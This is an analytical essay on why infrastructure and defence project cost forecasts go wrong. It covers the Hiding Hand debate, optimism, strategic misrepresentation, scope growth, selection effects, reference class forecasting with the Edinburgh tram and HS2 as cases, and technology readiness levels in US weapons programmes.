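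Flyvbjerg tested Hirschman's idea on a set of 2,062 projects with the same scope as the one above. He assumed that if the idea was right, benefits should usually exceed their forecast by more than costs do. This happened in only 20 percent of projects, compared with the roughly half we would expect if forecasting errors were unbiased. The 20 percent can only come from the 327 projects with figures for both costs and benefits, though Flyvbjerg later attributed it to all 2,062. Planners more often fail to foresee both high costs and low benefits, a pattern Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015) named in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*.

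Hirschman also expected planners to learn from these experiences and judge risks better, but the evidence on this is mixed. Flyvbjerg found that cost overruns showed no trend over time across 1,271 projects and that benefits worsened slightly across 625. Among the 327 projects with data on both costs and benefits, however, cost overruns fell by about 0.5 percent a year.

Flyvbjerg's criticism of Hirschman's evidence is convincing. Hirschman studied only 11 projects and privately admitted that he had wanted to emphasise unexpected successes. Even the paper mill later failed. But the statistical test does not quite match Hirschman's claim, because it compares a project with its forecast. A project that overran by 20 percent and met its benefit forecast counts as a failure of the Hiding Hand, even if the benefits were worth three times the final cost.

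Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, made the related objection that Flyvbjerg had left out benefits over a project's whole life, unintended effects and the problem-solving that Hirschman cared about. Of the 161 World Bank-funded projects Ika examined, 13 percent had been badly run but turned out well, and 3.1 percent had failed on both counts. The Hiding Hand was therefore about four times as common as its opposite, but still far from typical.

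Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, replied that Ika's data came from project supervisors, who had rated their projects from memory on a seven-point scale. People tend to remember their work favourably, and Ika had counted four of the seven points as success. The uneven scale explains little by itself, because random answers would produce only a third more good outcomes than bad ones among the badly run projects. The supervisors' stake in their own projects is a more serious problem. Flyvbjerg also cites a review which found that wider effects typically add 10 to 20 percent to a transport project's benefits. Adding 20 percent to the average railway's benefits would raise the benefit ratio from 0.66 to 0.79, far too little to offset a cost ratio of 1.40.

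### A closer look at 43 dams

*A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 2023) estimates the benefits of 43 dams over 40 years by calculating what it would have cost to generate the same electricity from fossil fuels. This method avoids both the first-year measure and the supervisors' memories. Of the 23 dams that overran by more than 10 percent, 14 were still worth more than they cost, with a combined net gain of $11.3 billion, while the other nine had a combined net loss of $2.3 billion. The paper concludes that the Hiding Hand usually helped, and that planners in poor countries should give some weight to starting promising dams before they have measured every risk.

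That conclusion overstates the role of ignorance. Judging by the paper's own figures, if the planners had known the real cost of each dam but kept their original forecast of its benefits, they would have rejected only four of the 14. The San Carlos dam in Colombia cost $982 million against an estimate of $785 million, but its forecast benefits were $1,228 million, so an accurate cost estimate would not have stopped it. The Yantan dam in China is a true case of the Hiding Hand, because it cost $858 million and its forecast benefits were only $561 million, but its actual benefits were $2,104 million.

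The four dams that planners would have rejected produced a net gain of about $1.8 billion, most of it from Yantan. That is less than the $2.3 billion lost on the nine bad dams, although planners might have approved some of those even with accurate costs. The data also don't show that ingenuity rescued the four, since a dam becomes more valuable when the fuel it replaces gets more expensive, whatever its managers do.

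Planners who had forecast both costs and benefits accurately would have built all 14 good dams and none of the nine bad ones. Ignorance helps only planners who would otherwise foresee the costs but miss the benefits. Hirschman could reply that this is the normal situation, because nobody can predict an invention. But planners can still look up how often unexpected benefits have rescued similar projects. Such benefits rescued at most four of the 23 dams that overran.

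## Finding out why a forecast is likely to be wrong

The record of past projects shows how far to distrust a forecast, but not what to do about it. If planners are sincerely optimistic, showing them how similar projects went may help. If they are hiding the real cost, they need different incentives rather than more data. Researchers have proposed four main explanations for cost overruns. People may be too optimistic about their own plans, promoters may lie to win approval, projects may grow after the first estimate, or sponsors may tend to choose projects whose estimates happen to be too low. Each would push average costs above the estimates, so telling them apart requires comparing their more specific predictions.

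### Sincere optimism

In 1979 the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky proposed the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to underestimate the time and cost of one's own task despite knowing how similar tasks went. They thought people predict by picturing the steps of their plan and give too little weight to how long similar plans took.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested the idea in 1994 by asking 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, about 1.6 times as long. Only about 30 percent finished in the time they had predicted. The students also estimated how long they would need if everything went as badly as possible, and their average estimate, 48.6 days, was still about a week too short. In another experiment, students gave dates by which they were 50, 75 and 99 percent sure of finishing a project of their own. Only 13,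 19 and 45 percent finished by those dates.

People seem to underestimate how long a task will take even when they know their own record. In a survey published in 1997, Canadian taxpayers posted their tax forms about a week later than they had predicted. They remembered their earlier years correctly but expected to be quicker this time.

If the planning fallacy explains overruns, forecasts should be too low even when nobody gains from a low figure, and people who forecast somebody else's task should not make the same mistake. Experiments support the second prediction, since observers tend to overestimate how long other people will take. Support for the first is weaker. In one experiment, people who made their predictions anonymously showed no optimism, which suggests that optimistic predictions are partly an attempt to make a good impression. Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie (2005) found that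 people remember past tasks as shorter than they were, so some forecasters may be drawing on past tasks but misremembering how long they took.

Most of these experiments also measure how long people take over personal tasks much smaller than building a railway, such as writing a thesis, although Sanna and colleagues (2005) found similar optimism about group tasks. Infrastructure planners, by contrast, forecast costs for a living and can learn from their colleagues' mistakes as well as their own.

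### Lying to win approval

The best-known argument that forecasters lie is based on transport projects. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared final costs with the estimates at the decision to build for 258 projects in 20 countries, completed between 1927 and 1998. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86 percent of them. The average overrun was 28 percent overall, 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads.

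The three researchers reached their conclusion by elimination. Honest mistakes, they argued, should include both overestimates and underestimates of cost, and should shrink as methods improve. These errors were nearly all underestimates and showed no significant trend over 70 years. Sincere optimism could also produce one-sided errors, but the researchers found it hard to believe that a whole profession would fail to learn from them for decades. That left *strategic misrepresentation*, deliberately understating costs or overstating benefits to get a project approved. Promoters have a motive, because a project that looks cheap is more likely to win funding and the penalties for a bad forecast are small. The researchers accepted that this was not final proof.

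The elimination is weaker than it looks, because the Canadian taxpayers show that people can know their record and still repeat it. *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) describes a 2003 exchange in which Kahneman and Lovallo also questioned the assumption that experts learn from their mistakes. Railway planners may find learning harder than taxpayers do, because they can wait 15 years to see how a forecast turned out.

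The lack of a trend is also weak evidence. The larger of the two tests covered 246 projects, whose overruns varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. If the completion dates had a standard deviation of 15 years, the margin of error on the trend would be about 3 percentage points a decade, so a steady improvement of one or two points a decade could easily have gone undetected.

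Later data have also weakened the claim that nearly all forecasting errors are in the same direction. In the 2026 Oxford comparison, only about 60 percent of the projects outside IT went over budget. An overview chapter, *Cost Overruns of Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2021), rejects the earlier finding that overruns are more common than underruns.

Interviews provide more direct evidence of lying. In the 1980s the planning scholar Martin Wachs interviewed officials, consultants and planners who had worked on American transit projects. In case after case, they told him that they had had to "cook" forecasts until the numbers satisfied their superiors. One planner had repeatedly raised the ridership forecast and lowered the cost forecast for a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the finished project disappointed, the politician told the press that the staff seemed to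 have made a big mistake. British planners gave similar accounts in 2004. *Truth and Lies About Megaprojects* (Flyvbjerg, 2007) quotes one who said that planners often know a budget is too low but struggle to tell politicians, because "high costs reduce the chances of national funding."

These interviews show that some forecasters lie, which a table of overruns cannot show, but they don't show how many do. Wachs called the abuse "nearly universal" but acknowledged that most of the evidence was circumstantial. The British interviews are not a fully independent check, because Wachs supervised Flyvbjerg's doctoral studies.

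If lying is the main cause, forecasts should be worst where promoters compete for other people's money and fairly accurate where a formula allocates it. Most American highway funds reach the states by formula, and roads in the 2002 study overran by less than half as much as railways. But railways may also be harder to build, so forecasts of use are a better test. In the 2007 lecture, Flyvbjerg reports that 25 railways carried an average of 51 percent fewer passengers than forecast, while 183 roads carried an average of 9.5 percent more traffic. About as many road forecasts were too low as too high. If optimism affected all planners equally, the road forecasts should also have been too high. The contrast fits lying better. However, 25 railways is a small sample, and road planners have an easier task because they can count the cars already on nearby roads.

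### Projects that change after the estimate

A third group of researchers thinks both sides of the argument over honesty overlook a simpler cause of overruns, which is that the finished project often differs from the one the planners first priced. In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) called the 2002 study's choice between error and lying a false dichotomy, and attributed overruns mainly to complexity and changes in scope. They also objected that the 258 projects were not a representative sample, and that the study should have measured overruns from the signed contract rather than the decision to build.

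Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied point by point in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*. The original study had already described its sample as probably unrepresentative and warned, as the Oxford group later did, that the true record was likely to be worse. The reply defended the study's baseline because the study was about how well informed the decision to build was. It also cited one of Love's studies, in which 55 of 58 Australian projects overran even when measured against the contract budget. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui had relied on a think tank's finding that most Australian projects finish close to their announced costs. But the think tank had removed 56 of the 542 projects in its main dataset as outliers, and had assumed no early overruns wherever it lacked data on early costs.

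The reply is convincing about measurement but less so about causes. It accepts that changes in scope cause overruns, but denies that they are the root cause, because planners know that projects tend to grow and should allow for it. The advice is sensible, but the argument makes the theory hard to refute, since any cost missing from the budget then counts as a sign of bias. The complaint about a false dichotomy is also partly justified for the 2002 study, which rejected optimism as a main cause. By 2018, Flyvbjerg and his 13 co-authors were treating optimism and lying as complementary explanations.

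If changes in scope are the main cause of cost overruns, the unchanged parts of a project should cost roughly what was estimated. This is hard to check. According to Eliasson, Swedish planning files record at best what planners added or removed, and rarely what each change cost. Much of the research relies on opinion instead. Andalib and Mills (2026), in *Rethinking the Study of Cost Overruns*, reviewed 108 studies and found that 61 percent used questionnaires or interviews in which people mostly rated a list of possible causes. People who build projects are unlikely to rate their own optimism or dishonesty as a major cause.

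Growth in a project's scope and concealment of its costs can also look alike. Andalib and Mills describe research on 12 Norwegian projects with exceptionally large overruns, whose costs rose by about 350 percent on average before construction and by about 45 percent during it. One began as an upgrade to an old ski jump and ended as two new hills and a large arena, a clear change in scope. Planners of the Oslo Opera House left road works out of the first estimate, although the building needed them from the start. The road works later cost more than the opera house itself, and in the accounts this also looks like growth in scope.

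Growth in scope also needs its own explanation, because new information could just as well make a project cheaper. In Sweden, cost estimates rose for about 70 percent of projects between when they first appeared in the national plan and when they were ready for construction. Eliasson argues that managers have little reason to save money once a project is in the plan, because it is very unlikely to be cancelled. Each addition has visible supporters, but nobody speaks up for the unnamed project elsewhere that the money could have paid for. Landowners and municipalities whose cooperation a project needs can also demand extras.

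Another possibility is that honest planners estimate the wrong quantity, a project's most likely cost instead of its average cost. The average is higher because costs can rise much further than they can fall. The most common change in the Swedish estimates was close to zero, which suggests that early estimates do describe the most likely cost. If this habit alone produced the 28 percent average overrun in the 2002 study, and costs followed a lognormal curve (a common skewed distribution), about 66 percent of projects would go over budget. That is well below the 86 percent in that study, but close to the 60 percent for projects outside IT in the 2026 comparison, where the average overrun was about 30 percent.

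### Choosing the lowest estimate

Suppose a government must choose one of ten projects, each of which would actually cost 100. Its estimators are honest and unbiased, but their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, so one project might get an estimate of 125, another 95 and another 70. The government picks the project with the lowest estimate.

The lowest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the winning estimate averages 100 − 1.54 × 20, or about 69. The project then costs 100, an overrun of about 45 percent, although nobody lied or made a systematic error. The same would happen to any planner, human or AI, that took the estimates at face value. The overrun would be about 30 percent with five candidates and about 60 percent with twenty.

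The decision analysts Smith and Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. They showed that when three options are equally good, the one that looks best falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The shortfall is smaller when the options really differ, because the one that looks best is then often the best. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best option 73 percent of the time, and the average shortfall is 0.54 standard deviations. The original paper gave 0.22 because of an error in its simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) fixed in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

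Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, applied the idea to infrastructure. They proved that unbiased forecasts will look too optimistic among completed projects whenever the forecasts influence which projects go ahead. This refutes the argument that honest errors must fall on both sides. To see how large the effect could be, they took 461 road and rail schemes that had competed for a place in the Swedish national plan and treated the recorded costs and benefits as the true ones. They then added random errors and selected the 100 schemes with the best apparent benefit-cost ratios. The chosen schemes overran by about 15 percent when the errors had a standard deviation of 30 percent, and by about 30 percent when it was 50 percent.

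Selection could even produce the main figures of the 2002 study. Suppose governments always chose the cheapest-looking of three projects with the same true cost. The chosen project would avoid an overrun only if all three estimates were too high, which happens one time in eight, so 88 percent of projects would overrun. If the estimates had a standard deviation of 25 percent, the lowest would average 79 percent of the true cost, giving an overrun of 27 percent. The study's actual figures were 86 and 28 percent. Selection therefore can't be ruled out from these two figures, though the match doesn't show that it caused the overruns. Eliasson and Fosgerau likewise say that they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not the conclusion.

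Selection is less convincing as an explanation of disasters. In the ten-project example, a fivefold overrun would require a winning estimate of 20, which would happen about once in 3,000 choices, or more often if the estimating errors had a fat tail. Selection also depends on real competition, so it would explain little about a project that a powerful minister had already decided to build. Sponsors who had been disappointed often enough could also learn to discount the lowest estimate. If the effect has lasted for decades, they have either not noticed it or had no reason to correct for it.

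### Telling the explanations apart

The evidence from Sweden is enough to reject the explanation that the methods for calculating costs give systematically low estimates. If they did, the estimates at the final go-ahead should also be too low, but they were nearly right on average. The large growth in estimates before that point is harder to interpret, because selection, additions to the project and pressure from its supporters could all have contributed. Eliasson argues that the Swedish Transport Administration has little motive to lie, since its budget does not depend on the estimate for any single project. But the government sometimes orders it to include projects before anyone has assessed them in detail, which gives outside promoters a chance to understate costs.

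Interviews can show that particular forecasters lied, and experiments can show that people are optimistic even when they have little to gain from it. Neither method shows how much lying or optimism contributes to the average overrun. Flyvbjerg and Kahneman eventually agreed that both operate, and that lying matters more as political pressure rises. This is plausible, but the size of an overrun doesn't show how much each cause contributed. According to the International Transport Forum's *Tackling Systematic Cost Overruns in Infrastructure Projects*, none of the current explanations entirely fits the data from actual projects.

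Eliasson and Fosgerau offer a test for selection. Under certain assumptions, selection would make forecasts most accurate for the projects that turn out best. If the records showed no such pattern, that would be evidence against selection. But finding the pattern would not rule out lying, since the promoters of weak projects have the most reason to lie.

Comparing projects approved in different ways would be more informative. If a project is certain to go ahead whatever its estimate, its promoter has less reason to lie and selection has no effect, so any remaining bias would point to optimism. If projects compete but estimators with no stake in them supply the figures, selection still has an effect but the motive to lie largely disappears. Such a study would still have to separate out changes in scope, which requires a record of what each change cost.

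Eliasson doubts that anyone can fully separate the causes, but thinks this matters little because the main remedy is the same for all of them. Governments should investigate more projects than they intend to build, and cancel those that turn out to be too expensive. This would help in all four cases, provided that governments learn the bad news before cancelling becomes costly. But the explanations also imply more specific remedies, some of which conflict.

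Optimistic planners need an outside estimate, such as one based on the record of similar projects. This does less to stop a dishonest promoter, who can lower the original figure to offset the correction. To deal with that, a sponsor can commission an independent estimate, publish it and make the promoter pay part of any overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also suggested financial, professional or even criminal penalties for consistent or foreseeable errors. If selection is the real cause, however, such penalties could punish honest people, such as the winning estimator in the ten-project example, who was no less careful than the other nine. If scope is the problem, the sponsor should complete more of the design before committing, and weigh the cost of each later addition against other uses of the money.

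When selection is why a forecast is likely to be wrong, sponsors need to change how they compare estimates. Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that demanding a higher benefit-cost ratio in response to past disappointments widens the gap between forecast and outcome, because a project then needs a luckier estimate to pass. Smith and Winkler instead recommend moving each estimate towards the average for comparable options, and moving less reliable estimates further.

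Suppose the ten projects' true costs differ, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the same as that of the estimating errors. The lowest estimate then averages about 56, and the true cost of that project averages about 78. The project is still a good choice because it costs less than average, but it will overrun its estimate by nearly 40 percent. Half of the variation in the estimates is error, so the sponsor should move each estimate halfway towards 100. This raises the lowest estimate from 56 to 78, which is correct on average. The ranking of the projects stays the same unless some estimates are less reliable than others, in which case a project with a slightly higher but much more reliable estimate can move ahead.

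## Correcting the estimate with the record of similar projects

Smith and Winkler's remedy moves an estimate towards the average of comparable options. *Reference class forecasting* applies a similar idea, correcting a new project's estimate by the errors planners made on finished projects of the same kind. Kahneman and Tversky proposed it in 1979 to counter the planning fallacy. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes how he and the consultancy COWI turned it into a procedure for the British government in 2004.

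The paper also retells a story from Kahneman's career. He was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and that the others had needed seven to ten years. He had not thought of this when he made his own estimate.

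### The procedure

The forecaster first chooses a class of finished projects that is large enough for statistics but still similar to the new project. Flyvbjerg and Budzier suggest at least 20 to 30 projects. The forecaster then calculates each project's cost ratio and sorts the ratios from lowest to highest. The sponsor decides what risk of overrun to accept, say 20 percent, and finds the ratio that only 20 percent of the class exceeded. If that ratio is 1.57, the *uplift*, or the amount to add to the new estimate, is 57 percent.

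The British guidance drew on 172 roads and 46 railways. The table applies the guidance's uplifts to a road and a railway, each initially estimated to cost £300 million.

| Accepted risk of overrun | Road uplift | Road budget | Rail uplift | Rail budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | £345 million | 40% | £420 million |
| 20% | 32% | £396 million | 57% | £471 million |
| 10% | 45% | £435 million | 68% | £504 million |

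A city that budgets £420 million for the railway has an even chance of overrunning. Budgeting £471 million cuts the risk to one in five. (Flyvbjerg's paper gives £504 million for a one-in-five risk, but that is the figure for one in ten.) The higher figures are less certain than they look because they rest on few projects. Only about nine of the 46 railways overran by more than 57 percent.

These uplifts assume that the new project is as risky as the class. Flyvbjerg would allow a lower one only with evidence that the planners estimate better than their predecessors. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes a longer version of the method that gives the planners' judgement some weight. They guess where their project will fall, then move the guess towards the class average. The less accurately such guesses have predicted past results, the further they move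 it. Suppose the class averages a ratio of 1.4, the planners expect 1.1, and the correlation between past guesses and outcomes is 0.3. The corrected ratio is 1.4 + 0.3 × (1.1 − 1.4), or 1.31.

### Edinburgh's tram

The first recorded use of the British uplifts was in October 2004, on Edinburgh's proposed Tram Line 2. Transport Initiatives Edinburgh (TIE), a company owned by the city council, put the base cost at £255 million and added 25 percent for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Arup checked the figures for the Scottish Parliament. It applied the rail uplifts to the base cost, which gave £357 million at a 50 percent risk of overrun and £400 million at 20 percent, and concluded that TIE had probably allowed too little.

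*Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) describes how TIE reduced its allowance for optimism to nothing over the next three years. In 2005 TIE classed the tram as "standard civil engineering", a category based on only three road schemes. The starting uplift for that category was 44 percent, compared with 66 percent for the category that included light rail. TIE then cut the uplift to 24 percent on the grounds that it was managing its 237 listed risks better. In 2006 it dropped the uplift and relied on its own risk analysis. By the final business case in 2007, the reserve was 15 percent of construction costs, which TIE thought had a 90 percent chance of being enough. In the British rail data, a 90 percent chance required a reserve of 68 percent.

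An analysis like TIE's starts with experts listing what could go wrong and guessing the probability and cost of each item. A computer then simulates the project many times. The result leaves out every risk that nobody listed. The range will also be too narrow if the simulation treats the risks as independent, because on real projects one problem often causes others. For example, 200 independent risks, each with a one in four chance of costing £1 million, would cost £50 million on average, with only about a 10 percent chance of exceeding £58 million.

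The official guidance was also too lenient. As the design advanced, it let the rail uplift fall from 40 percent to 6 percent on top of the average result of the risk analysis, even though the 40 percent was already the figure for projects at the final decision to build. TIE did not meet even the lower standard. Flyvbjerg and Budzier calculated that it required a reserve of £72.6 million for both phases of the tram, and TIE's was £51.6 million.

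By 2008 the plan was a line from the airport to Newhaven, with a budget of £512 million that included a £31 million reserve. The tram opened in 2014, three years late, at a cost of £776 million, according to Brown, Lux and Cowan's *Reference Class Forecasting and its application to Fusion power plant cost estimates*. It was 52 percent over budget, and the line stopped in the city centre instead of reaching Newhaven. If the sponsors had repeated Arup's calculation in 2008, they would have got about £673 million at a 50 percent risk of overrun and £755 million at a 20 percent risk. Even the higher figure would have been slightly too low, but it was far closer than TIE's.

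Flyvbjerg thinks the method has little potential where promoters understate costs on purpose, because they don't want an accurate forecast. Kahneman told Park (2021, *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*) that he was more hopeful if an independent body did the check. The Edinburgh tram project fits both views. An independent firm applied the uplifts properly once, but the company that wanted the tram produced the later estimates.

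### Whether it improves forecasts

Park studied 107 large projects in Britain, which made the method compulsory in 2003, and the United States, which did not. The average British overrun fell from 38 percent before the change to 5 percent after it. British projects also finished within budget more often than their target rate, and American ones less often. The 38 percent figure is weak because the government no longer held the old records, so Park took it from a 2002 study of many kinds of public projects.

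Even if the fall in overruns is real, it may mean only that budgets grew. Raising every budget by 31 percent would turn an average overrun of 38 percent into one of 5 percent without changing the final cost of any project. The larger budgets would still help a treasury that has to find the money. But raising every budget by the same percentage corrects only the average error and does not show which estimates are bad.

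Comparisons on past data mostly favour the method. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) found that it predicted both cost and time better than simulation or extrapolation from a project's progress so far. However, *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 papers by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, notes that this comparison used a single construction project. The review also describes research on Turkish buildings in which the method was the most accurate early on, but statistical models did better once the design was complete. A study of transport projects in Iceland found no clear reason to adopt the method, probably because forecasts there were already good. In Sweden, where Eliasson found an average overrun of 4 percent, a 40 percent uplift would give the average railway about a third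 more money than it needed.

The best-known failure is HS2. Brown and colleagues report that Oxford Global Projects, Budzier's firm, used 526 past projects to help set the railway's 2020 budget. The estimate before any uplift was £34.7 billion. Adding 18 percent to the remaining costs gave a target of £40 billion, with a 50 percent risk of overrun, and adding 37 percent gave a funding limit of £45 billion, with a 25 percent risk. The low end of the latest estimate is £70.9 billion in 2019 prices.

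One project in four should exceed a limit set at a 25 percent risk, so the overrun alone does not discredit the method. Oxford Global Projects tells clients that its forecasts do not guarantee accuracy. But HS2 is set to exceed the limit by at least 58 percent, and even the larger uplifts of 2004 would have raised the limit only to about £51 billion. One plausible reason is that HS2 was less ready to build than the projects in its class were when their sponsors committed to them. Crossrail, a railway across London, rejected these uplifts in favour of its own risk analysis, and its cost rose by 28 percent, from £14.8 billion to £18.9 billion. Two railways are too few to compare the approaches, but they show that the uplift matters less than the quality of the estimate it is applied to.

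### Choosing the class

TIE's three road schemes are an example of a promoter choosing a convenient reference class. Statistical tests can limit this freedom but not remove it. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) considered 22 waste stores, 194 nuclear power plants and 31 underground mines as possible classes for a deep store for Swiss nuclear waste, which has no close precedent. The median overrun was 68 percent for the power plants and zero for the deepest mines, so the estimate depended heavily on the choice of class.

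The study found no significant difference in cost overruns between the waste stores and the power plants, so it pooled them and left out the mines. The resulting uplifts were 67 percent at a 50 percent risk, 202 percent at a 20 percent risk and 427 percent at a 5 percent risk. Testing for differences is better than choosing a class by judgment alone, but a test on so few waste stores could easily miss a real difference. The shallower mines did not differ significantly from the stores either, and power plants made up nine tenths of the final class. A project's critics can also prefer one class to another, and the foundation that commissioned the study had already called for a larger safety surcharge.

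Planners can also avoid the comparison by insisting that their project is unlike any other. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call this *uniqueness bias*, and their 2025 article *The Uniqueness Trap* argues that managers often think their project has no precedent when it does. Projects are usually specific to a place but rarely unique in the world, according to Flyvbjerg and Budzier's 2019 *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, which concerned a Canadian dam. For example, a city's first metro is new to the city, but many other cities have built one.

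Fusion power plants, which would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, have a better claim to be new, because there are no finished plants to learn from. *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard* (Woodruff, Durham and colleagues, 2026) describes how planners instead build mixed classes of projects from nuclear fission, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport. It calls this the only practical method for now, but leaves open whether the risks of one field carry over to another.

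The corrected estimate depends largely on the mix of projects used for comparison. With the average ratios in the Oxford table, a fusion plant estimated at £10 billion would cost £13.9 billion if it overran like a railway, £16 billion if it overran like an aerospace project and £22 billion if it overran like a fission plant. For Britain's prototype fusion plant, known as STEP, the UK Atomic Energy Authority commissioned a reference class of more than 250 projects, but the resulting uplift is confidential. Brown and colleagues, who work on STEP, made a small check with public data and suggest adding more than 100 percent. Their average increase of 118 percent may be overstated, because the same paper describes Crossrail's 28 percent rise as 128 percent. If the average contains the same error, the true increase could be as low as 18 percent.

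### Fat tails and tempting reserves

A fat tail makes the uplift harder to choose. Among the 269 dams with cost data in the Muskrat Falls report, the median overrun was 32 percent and the mean was 96 percent. The worst, the Višegrad dam in Bosnia, overran by 5,142 percent. Without it, the mean would have been 77 percent.

British guidance recommends that sponsors with many projects use the uplift that leaves a 50 percent risk of overrun, on the theory that savings on some projects will pay for overruns on others. When overruns have a fat tail, the savings won't cover them. That uplift is 34 percent for dams, so a government that built a large number of average dams would budget 1.34 times the original estimates and spend 1.96 times. It should use the mean overrun instead, even though the mean is uncertain.

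For a single dam, limiting the risk of an overrun to 20 percent requires an uplift of 104 percent on the original estimate. The uplift makes an overrun less likely but gives little idea of how large one could be. About a tenth of the dams overran by 207 percent or more, so roughly half of those that used up this larger reserve would also have cost more than three times their original estimate. A sponsor who could not survive such a result needs a way to stop or shrink the project as well as a reserve.

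Contractors and managers who know that a large reserve is available tend to spend it, which Flyvbjerg and Budzier call the "red-meat syndrome". They recommend dividing the reserve so that nobody controls more than they are likely to need. On the £300 million railway, the project manager could hold £120 million, enough for a 50 percent risk, while the funder kept the next £51 million. At Heathrow's Terminal 5, contractors received a share of whatever remained in the reserve, which gave them a reason not to spend it.

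Flyvbjerg and Budzier also suggest comparing a project's cost per unit with that of past projects, to catch planners who pad their budgets for fear of an overrun.

### Better numbers and the same project

The most serious objection is that the method changes only the forecast. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) stresses that the method does not aim to make a project cheaper. Critics cited by Cantarelli and colleagues add that it deals with the effects of overruns and ignores their causes. Edinburgh's tram would have met the same difficulties with a budget of £755 million, and its managers might have taken less care with the money.

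Corrected cost estimates change which projects start. Suppose a road and a railway each promise benefits worth 1.3 times their cost. If the government raises both cost estimates enough to leave a 50 percent risk of overrun, the road's ratio falls to 1.13 and the railway's to 0.93. A government that required benefits to exceed costs would then build only the road. The correction doesn't make either project cheaper, but the public gets more for its money because the government doesn't build the railway.

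In Edinburgh the correction would have mattered because funding was limited. The final business case gave a benefit-cost ratio of 1.77, and adding 52 percent to the cost would have lowered it only to about 1.16, so the benefits would still have exceeded the costs. But the council and the Scottish government had committed no more than £545 million. With a forecast of £673 million, they would have had to find more money, shorten the line or drop it before signing the contracts. Instead, they paid more and shortened the line after construction had begun.

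Correcting an estimate helps only if someone acts on the new number. Kahneman's team heard an expert's figures for similar projects but carried on writing its curriculum. The team finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

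## Checking for unproven technology and tightly linked parts

A correction based on similar projects will be too small if the new project relies on unproven technology, or if its parts are so tightly linked that a fault in one forces changes in many others. Planners can check for both before committing any money. Most of the evidence on unproven technology comes from weapons programmes, and much of that on linked parts comes from IT.

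### How ready the technology is

A *technology readiness level* is a score from 1 to 9 for how thoroughly a technology has been proven. NASA devised the scale, and the US military later adopted it.

| Level | What developers have achieved |
|---|---|
| 1 | They have observed the basic principle |
| 2 | They have worked out a possible use for it |
| 3 | Experiments confirm the main idea |
| 4 | The main parts work together in a laboratory |
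| 5 | The main parts work together in realistic conditions |
| 6 | A prototype works in realistic conditions |
| 7 | A prototype works where people will actually use it |
| 8 | The finished system has passed its tests |
| 9 | The finished system has worked on real missions |

GAO counts a technology as mature at level 7, or at level 6 for satellites, because testing in space is difficult.

Starting development with immature technology tends to cause redesign, because engineers have to design everything else around a guess. Suppose they are designing an aircraft to carry a radar that has worked only in a laboratory. They guess it will weigh 200 kilograms and use 10 kilowatts of power, and they size the nose, the generator and the cooling system to match. Three years later the radar works, but it weighs 300 kilograms and uses 15 kilowatts. The aircraft needs a stronger nose, a bigger generator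 and more cooling. These add weight, so the engineers may have to revise the wings as well. If the factory has already built 50 aircraft, mechanics will also have to take all 50 apart.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports a problem of this last kind with the US Air Force's KC-46 refuelling tanker. The system operators use to watch the refuelling boom gives a poor sense of depth, so they could scratch the aircraft they are refuelling. The replacement system is late, and Boeing had already delivered 101 tankers by January 2026. The Air Force says accepting tankers now and fixing them later is the fastest and cheapest way to get a fully working fleet.

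The assessment covers 104 of the costliest US weapons programmes, with an expected combined cost of more than $2.4 trillion. Major programmes are expected to take just over 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability. This average may be too low because it excludes six programmes that do not yet have a new delivery date.

During the year, cost estimates rose by a total of $122.08 billion for 46 of the 72 major programmes with cost data and fell by $47.3 billion for 16 of them, which implies a net rise of about $75 billion. GAO gives a net rise of $51.8 billion, perhaps because the figures cover slightly different sets of programmes. Either amount is only 2 or 3 percent of the $2.4 trillion, but growth at that rate for 12 years would add roughly 30 to 45 percent. Some of the increase comes from larger orders, such as more aircraft carriers, rather than overruns.

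The Department of Defense also has a fast route, the "middle tier of acquisition", for systems that are ready enough to prototype or field within five years. Of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 had technology at level 6 or below, some of it at level 3 or 4. Eight of these 18 are still on the route, and seven of those eight still have immature technology. Another 11 programmes started without identifying which technologies were critical. The Army identified the critical technologies for its XM30 combat vehicle only seven years after choosing the fast route, and then found that several were immature.

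GAO contrasts these programmes with the F-15EX fighter, which started with all its critical technologies at level 7 or above and reached full-rate production within five years. But the F-15EX updates an aircraft that first flew in 1972, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of mature technology from the benefit of attempting something easier. This may not matter much for GAO's advice, which is to attempt less at first. GAO recommends that programmes on the fast route start with mature technology and develop the rest separately, and the department has agreed.

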